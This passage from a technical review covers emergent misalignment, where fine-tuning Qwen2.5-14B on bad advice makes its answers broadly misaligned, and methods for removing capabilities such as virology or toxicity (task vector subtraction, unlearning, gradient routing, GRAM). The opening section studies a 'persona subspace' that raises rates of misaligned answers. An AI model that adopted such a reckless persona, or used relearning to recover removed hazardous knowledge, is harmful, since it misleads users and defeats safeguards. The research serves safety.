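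*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, from July 2026, tests the persona explanation on Qwen2.5-14B. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected who seemed to be speaking. For each of four topics, the four main directions of these differences formed a persona subspace. The subspaces for different topics had an average overlap of 0.51, compared with 0.0008 expected for random subspaces.

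The experimenter then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this subspace in one of two ways. The activation experiment removed the subspace from the activations on every pass through the network. The weight experiment removed it from the gradients at each training step, so training could not change what the matrices wrote along those directions. Narrow adherence measures how consistently the model gives the bad advice it was trained on.

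| Blocked during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers (%) | Narrow adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, activation experiment | 27.7 | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace in activations | 0.0 | 0.000 |
| Random subspace in activations | 27.5 | – |
| Nothing, weight experiment | 26.7 | 0.902 |
| Persona subspace in weight gradients | 26.6 | 0.819 |

Blocking the activations prevented broad misalignment completely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task. It may have lost the ability to represent a bad adviser. This is hard to judge because narrow adherence is measured with the same alignment ratings as the main result. Anything that raises those ratings everywhere also lowers measured adherence. Blocking the weight gradients left the narrow task mostly intact and had no effect on broad misalignment.

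A layer's contribution along the persona subspace shows how these results can both hold. If $P$ projects onto the subspace, the contribution is

$$P\,W\,h(x)$$

Blocking the gradients keeps $PW$ fixed, but fine-tuning can still change the layer's input $h(x)$ through earlier layers, and so move the activations along the persona directions. Removing the subspace from the activations prevents this movement, whichever layer causes it. The comparison between the two experiments isn't exact, because the activation experiment trained seven types of matrix in each layer, while the weight experiment trained only the two that write to the network's main stream of activations.

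Other tests confirm that the subspace affects behaviour. Adding it to the activations of the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%, while adding a random direction of equal length had no such effect. But removing it from the activations of a model that had already learned the bad advice eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Subtracting the persona directions from the finished weights, where they made up just 0.3% of the squared size of the fine-tuning update, did not reduce broad misalignment.

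Some weight directions do seem to affect misaligned behaviour, although they are not the ones found in the activations. The experimenter built a second subspace from the updates of three misaligned models and prevented a new fine-tuning run from changing the weights within it. The model's preference for misaligned answers, measured by their log-probability relative to acceptable ones, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace of the same size. But the corresponding score for portraying a bad character on request also fell, from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random subspace left it almost unchanged. So even directions taken from the weights did not separate the unwanted behaviour from a related ability that an engineer might want to keep.

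## Removing a capability by subtraction or by separation built in during training

Blocking chosen directions during fine-tuning can protect a behaviour but cannot remove one the network already has. An engineer can remove a capability by editing the trained network, for example by subtracting a task vector, or by training the network from the start so that the unwanted capability collects in weights reserved for deletion.

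### What a safe removal requires

A removal is safe if the target capability disappears, the network's other abilities don't change, and a little further training does not bring the capability back. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) includes all three among its criteria for unlearning. The capability must also stay gone when a user rephrases the request. Resistance to relearning matters because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, and many unlearned models recover the missing knowledge from a few examples.

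Weight disentanglement covers only the second condition. In a perfectly disentangled network, subtracting a task vector would not change the outputs for inputs outside that task, but the definition does not constrain how poorly the network then performs the task or how easily it relearns it.

Removing hazardous knowledge can conflict with preserving legitimate uses. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may reconstruct a deleted chemical synthesis from the ordinary chemistry it retains, while removing that chemistry too would damage legitimate uses. They consider unlearning better suited to deleting specific records, such as personal data, than to controlling broad capabilities.

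### Subtracting a toxicity vector

When Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in 2022, they tested it on a language model as well as CLIP. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8 and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights. An automatic classifier then rated the toxicity of 1,000 texts from each model. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles.

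| Model | Toxic texts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57 | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | Over 10 billion |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make toxic comments less likely, destroyed its ability to write anything. Subtraction cut toxicity sixfold with little other harm to the model, while a random vector had no effect, so the direction of the edit mattered. Subtraction's advantage over fine-tuning on non-toxic comments is less certain, because the two methods produced 8 and 18 toxic texts, respectively.

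These measurements don't test relearning, and there is reason to expect it would be easy. A task vector records only what fine-tuning changed, but GPT-2's ability to write abuse came from pre-training. Subtracting the vector makes abuse unlikely without deleting whatever produces it, and a short run of fine-tuning on toxic comments would push the weights back in the direction they came from. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) makes the related argument that, when a method disrupts a model's activations, an attacker can undo the change most easily if it is concentrated in the dominant directions. The paper's own method therefore confines the change to minor directions.

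Later methods are more selective about what they subtract. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes one that fine-tunes several models on the unwanted data with different settings, then subtracts only the weight changes that have the same sign in every model. *Unmerge* (2026) learns which part of a fine-tuned model's weight change lies in a "forget subspace" and subtracts that part, so it needs no separate vector for the unwanted data. Selective subtraction is most useful when the wanted and unwanted tasks are similar, because the theorems on negation support plain subtraction only for tasks that are irrelevant to each other or contradictory.

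### Side effects on groups of people

A single control task can miss damage that falls on particular groups. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) split a hate-speech dataset by the gender or race group attached to each text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on each group's texts and added the resulting task vectors. They measured fairness by comparing, across groups, how often the model flagged texts and how often it was wrong.

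Task arithmetic did not consistently reduce fairness. Adding all the group vectors together gave fairer results than ordinary fine-tuning on all the data for five of seven gender groups and three of eight race groups. The effects of single vectors were less even. Adding the vector for women to an already fine-tuned model improved accuracy for trans women, but fairness for men tended to worsen as the coefficient grew. The Native American vector increased disparities while overall accuracy stayed stable, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the dataset has only 153 texts for this group.

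These experiments only added vectors, but they show that a vector trained on one group's data can change results for other groups without changing the average. Subtraction could have the same effect, so anyone who subtracts a vector for abusive language should test the result for each group.

### Damage that accumulates over repeated removals

Requests to delete data arrive one after another, so a company may have to edit the same model many times. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, tested repeated removal on a Phi model trained on facts about invented authors. For each removal, they fine-tuned the current model on data about four of these authors, subtracted the resulting vector, and used the edited model as the starting point for the next removal.

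The table gives a combined score for the knowledge the model should have kept. ALKN is Wuerkaixi and colleagues' own method.

| Removals so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | 0.524 | 0.483 | 0.458 | 0.387 | 0.325 | 0.296 |
| ALKN | 0.524 | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.453 |

The model lost 43% of its score after five plain subtractions, compared with 13% for ALKN. Gradient ascent did much worse than either, ending with a score of 0.081 even with extra training on data the model was meant to retain.

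Part of the damage is the sum of five separate losses. The rest comes from earlier removals affecting later ones. Using another unlearning method, Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that earlier removals had lowered the probability of correct answers about authors not yet removed, probably because the data for different authors have the same format and similar content. The next removal then starts from partly forgotten facts, and fine-tuning on them produces larger weight changes. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit has size $1 - p$. When $p$ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, that size rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so the resulting vector is longer and subtracting it does more harm.

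ALKN counters this with softer training targets for partly forgotten facts, a learned mask that steers each removal towards new weights, and smaller steps on weights that earlier removals changed. The final score fell from 0.453 to 0.335 without the soft targets, to 0.389 without the mask, and to 0.377 without the smaller steps. All three of these versions also forgot more of the target data, so some of the drop reflects more aggressive removal.

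### Checking whether unlearning changes the right weights

A model that no longer gives an answer may still store it. To check, researchers would need to know which weights hold the knowledge, and they cannot use an estimate from one localisation method as the standard for judging another. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing in advance which weights will hold the knowledge.

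They took two open language models, with 1 and 7 billion weights, and the personal details of 1,200 invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, which excluded the last two layers and a few other parts. Then they continued pre-training on ordinary text and text about these people. Ordinary text updated all the weights. For text about a person, the training code set the gradient to zero everywhere except in that group's 5%. They chose three groups to be forgotten and three to be remembered, so the unwanted details entered the model through a known 15% of the eligible weights.

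After unlearning, Boglioni and colleagues rate every weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed the planting. The localisation score is the probability that a random weight from the planted 15% is rated higher than a random weight from the rest. The score is 0.5 for indiscriminate editing and 1 for perfect targeting.

On email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, which trains a model away from the answers it should forget. SimNPO scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method that received the list of planted weights and changed only those scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate knowledge before editing it, located it no better than SimNPO and made the model forget less.

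The researchers next tested whether the addresses would resurface. They fine-tuned the unlearned models to answer questions about other invented people, then tried 200 times to extract each forgotten detail. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the addresses, SimNPO leaked fewer, and the oracle leaked the fewest. But SimNPO leaked as few phone and driver's licence numbers as the oracle.

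Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes unlearning more robust. Their comparison only partly supports this, because the oracle also uses a different training objective from SimNPO. Running the oracle's objective on a random 15% of the weights would show how much of its robustness comes from the choice of weights. The test was also easier than a real deletion because the details to forget and the details to keep were always of different types. The researchers separated the types because some methods worked poorly when both sets were, for example, email addresses.

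There is stronger evidence that SimNPO can suppress an answer while editing almost at random. Answering a question about a planted person depends on the planted weights and many others, so changing the other weights can block the answer without erasing the planted information. Successfully removing a capability is therefore poor evidence of where it was stored.

### Gradient routing

LACUNA borrows its masking technique from work that aims to make removal easy. If training confines a capability to known weights, an engineer can remove it by deleting them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by making the path of the gradients depend on the training example. For an activation $a$ and a mask $m$, the network computes

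$$m \cdot a + (1 - m) \cdot \text{stop}(a)$$

where stop returns $a$ unchanged but lets no gradient through. The sum always equals $a$, so the mask has no effect on the network's output. During training, it multiplies the gradient that flows back through $a$. With $m = 0$, the example cannot change the weights that produce this activation by way of $a$.

To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues first add extra neurons to some layers, then train the network from scratch. For chosen words in the unwanted data, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers so that the extra neurons do most of the learning. They then delete the extra neurons and briefly fine-tune the network on other data to repair the damage.

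One test of gradient routing used a network with 28 million weights trained on children's stories. The unwanted stories, a fifth of the total, were those that mentioned forests or trees. The ideal comparison was data filtering, which trains a new network without the unwanted stories. When every unwanted story was labeled, filtering resisted relearning best. Gradient routing resisted it only as well as RMU, a standard unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted data. When some labels were missing, however, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted capability than filtering did.

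This is surprising, because the unlabelled stories trained the whole network in the ordinary way. Cloud and colleagues explain it by absorption, in which labelled examples first build useful features in the reserved neurons. Those features already reduce the error on similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn.

A network with output $u + w$ illustrates this, where $u$ is the reserved weight, $w$ is the general one, and the target on unwanted data is 1. Ordinary training from zero moves both weights to 0.5, so deleting $u$ leaves an output of 0.5. If labelled examples have already moved $u$ to 0.8 while $w$ is still 0, training on unlabelled examples splits the remaining error of 0.2 equally between the weights, which end at 0.9 and 0.1. Deleting $u$ then leaves an output of only 0.1. The effect requires the reserved weight to be active on unlabelled examples,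 and it did not appear in an older design that switches between separate modules for wanted and unwanted data.

In a larger network of 0.7 billion weights, deletion damaged more than the target capability. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. After repair on general text and retraining on two virology examples, the loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. The final model lost more virology than anything else, but this result required the repair step.

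### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method so that the network practises working without its reserved weights. Their version, selective gradient masking, reserves a few neurons and one attention head in every layer and treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | Reserved weights while computing the output | Weights that training updates |
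|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Active | Reserved only |
| Labelled as wanted | Set to zero | General only |
| Unlabelled | Active | All |

For unwanted data, the method computes every gradient as usual and then discards the ones for the general weights. After training, the engineer sets the reserved weights to zero. Gradient routing instead blocks gradients at the activations, which distorts the gradients that reach earlier layers and still lets unwanted data update some general weights.

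The main experiment trained a network of 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and treated biology, 3.7% of the text, as unwanted. In each layer, the reserved part was 64 of the 4,096 neurons and one of the 32 attention heads. A topic classifier supplied the labels, so biology in articles on other subjects went unlabelled. Only a random tenth of the non-biology articles counted as labelled.

Two networks trained on filtered data served as comparisons. Weak filtering left out articles labelled as biology, while strict filtering also left out those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given loss on general knowledge, the masked network had a higher loss on biology than either. It also kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered network did. However, it learned more slowly, ending with the general loss that an ordinary network reaches with 5%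 to 6% less computation.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on a mixture of half biology and half other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary network:

| Method | Biology text needed to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 |
| Weak filtering | 85 |
| Strict filtering | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, and the masked network needed two-thirds of that amount to catch up, which is close to learning the subject from scratch. A small part of this resistance to relearning may come from the network's slightly worse general ability. When it was compared with a weakly filtered network at the same general loss, its advantage in resisting relearning disappeared in the later stages of fine-tuning.

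Removing a capability this way does not stop a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share this weakness with data filtering. They measured loss rather than performance on dangerous tasks because their networks were too small for those tasks.

### Leakage at larger scale

To measure how much unwanted knowledge ends up in the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained networks on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted capability. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and deleted the reserved weights after training. Then they worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary network would need to reach the same Spanish loss. Leakage is this number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. In one run, the general weights learned as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary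 network would learn from 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because the network learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

This quantity is narrower than the leakage of a task vector, but the idea is similar. It fell consistently as networks grew from 8 to 64 million weights. In the largest network, it stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. But the amount of training data grew with the network, and the reserved part stayed the same size, so the trend does not isolate the effect of network size. English and Spanish also use mostly different words, which probably makes them easier to separate than harmless and dangerous biology.

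*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled built-in separation to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for each restricted subject. The main experiments restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training text on a restricted subject always updates that subject's modules, and updates the shared core half of the time. Removing the modules removes most of what the network had learned about the subject.

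Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary network needs to reach the same loss. When only half of the data had labels, GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering, with ratios of 0.60 and 0.85 in networks of 800 million weights. With full labels, GRAM stayed close to filtering from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both removed subjects more thoroughly as networks grew. This trend does not confirm that leakage keeps falling, because it also appears in filtered networks, which have no modules. Roland and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn more subject-specific knowledge, so they lose more when a subject is removed. They trained only one network of each kind at the two largest sizes, and do not know whether later training to follow instructions would preserve the separation.

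### When forced localisation fails

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, report much worse results from forcing knowledge into reserved neurons. They wanted to remove a network's memory of 100 children's stories, each of which appeared 128 times among 20,000 other stories. The repeated stories updated only the reserved neurons, and the other stories updated only the general ones. Even with all its neurons in place, the network predicted new stories considerably worse than an ordinary network did. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and deletion did more damage the longer the network had trained.

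Ghosal and colleagues trace the second problem to co-adaptation. The reserved neurons stay active while the general neurons train, so the general neurons learn to rely on them. Suppose the correct output for a new story is 1 and the reserved neurons contribute 0.3. The general neurons then learn to contribute 0.7, and deleting the reserved neurons leaves an output of 0.7. The researchers prove that this happens in a simple linear network, even though ordinary stories never update the reserved neuron.

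The set-ups differ in ways that probably explain most of the disagreement with the Wikipedia experiment:

| | Ghosal and colleagues' masking | Selective gradient masking on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted material | Exact copies of certain stories | A whole subject |
| Other training data | Stories of the same kind | Mostly different subjects |
| Unwanted share of training | About 39% of stories shown | 3.7% of tokens |
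| Neurons that other data update | General only | All for 90% of it, general only for the rest |
| Practice without reserved weights | None | On a tenth of the other data |

The repeated stories were good examples of how to write a story, so keeping them away from the general neurons deprived those neurons of useful training data. A network can learn less about history or geography from biology articles. Training without the reserved weights directly counters co-adaptation, since the general weights must then produce the whole output. Cloud and colleagues' version does not include such training, which is consistent with the large rise in general loss when they deleted their virology neurons.

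Ghosal and colleagues' own solution, called memorization sinks, follows a similar principle. In their small network, 70% of the neurons are active on every story and learn from all of them. Each story also activates its own fixed selection from the other 30%. Deleting that 30% left the network about as good at new stories as an ordinary one, and raised its loss on the repeated stories to about two-thirds of the loss of a network that had never memorised them. In networks of up to 1.7 billion weights, the deletion closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated and new stories. The shared neurons therefore still hold part of the memory, a compromise that lets them learn from all the data. GRAM makes a similar compromise by letting restricted text update its core.

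### Imposed separation and ordinary training

Selective gradient masking and GRAM show that a transformer can keep most of a broad capability in a small set of weights and remain nearly as good at everything else. A separated solution is therefore possible, and if an ordinary network mixes its capabilities, the reason may be that nothing in training favours separating them. Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a small linear network that could memorise a text through either general or separate features. Gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, so it reuses the general features and does not reach the separated solution.

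Their experiments with ordinary training suggest that the result depends on what the network has to store. When a network had memorised strings of random tokens, one method of finding and deleting the responsible neurons removed the strings with little other damage. The same method struggled with memorised stories that resembled the rest of the data. This agrees with the ablation studies that found separate neurons for Chinese and English but not for biology and physics. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that deleting added weights removed nearly all of an unwanted behaviour after routed training, but left much of it when every example had trained all the added weights.

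Failed unlearning is limited evidence that capabilities are mixed together. In LACUNA, training put the knowledge to be forgotten into known weights, separate from those used for the people to be remembered, yet ordinary unlearning methods still edited weights almost at random. A method that fails on a normal network may likewise have missed a separation that exists.

Absorption also makes it harder to distinguish separation imposed during training from separation that occurs without being forced. Shilov and colleagues took a network trained with masking, switched the masking off and measured the gradients from new text. Spanish still produced much stronger updates in the reserved weights than English did. Once labelled examples had started the separation, ordinary gradients tended to maintain it. This tendency was only partial, because the general weights received updates of similar size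 from both languages.

Deleting reserved weights differs from adding or subtracting task vectors. Roland and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They also trained a separate LoRA adapter, which is a low-rank task vector, for each restricted subject on a frozen network. Used one at a time, the adapters performed about as well as GRAM's modules. When all four adapters were added, performance fell on every subject. GRAM's modules worked together without loss, even though they had never all been active at once during training. Roland and colleagues do not yet know why.
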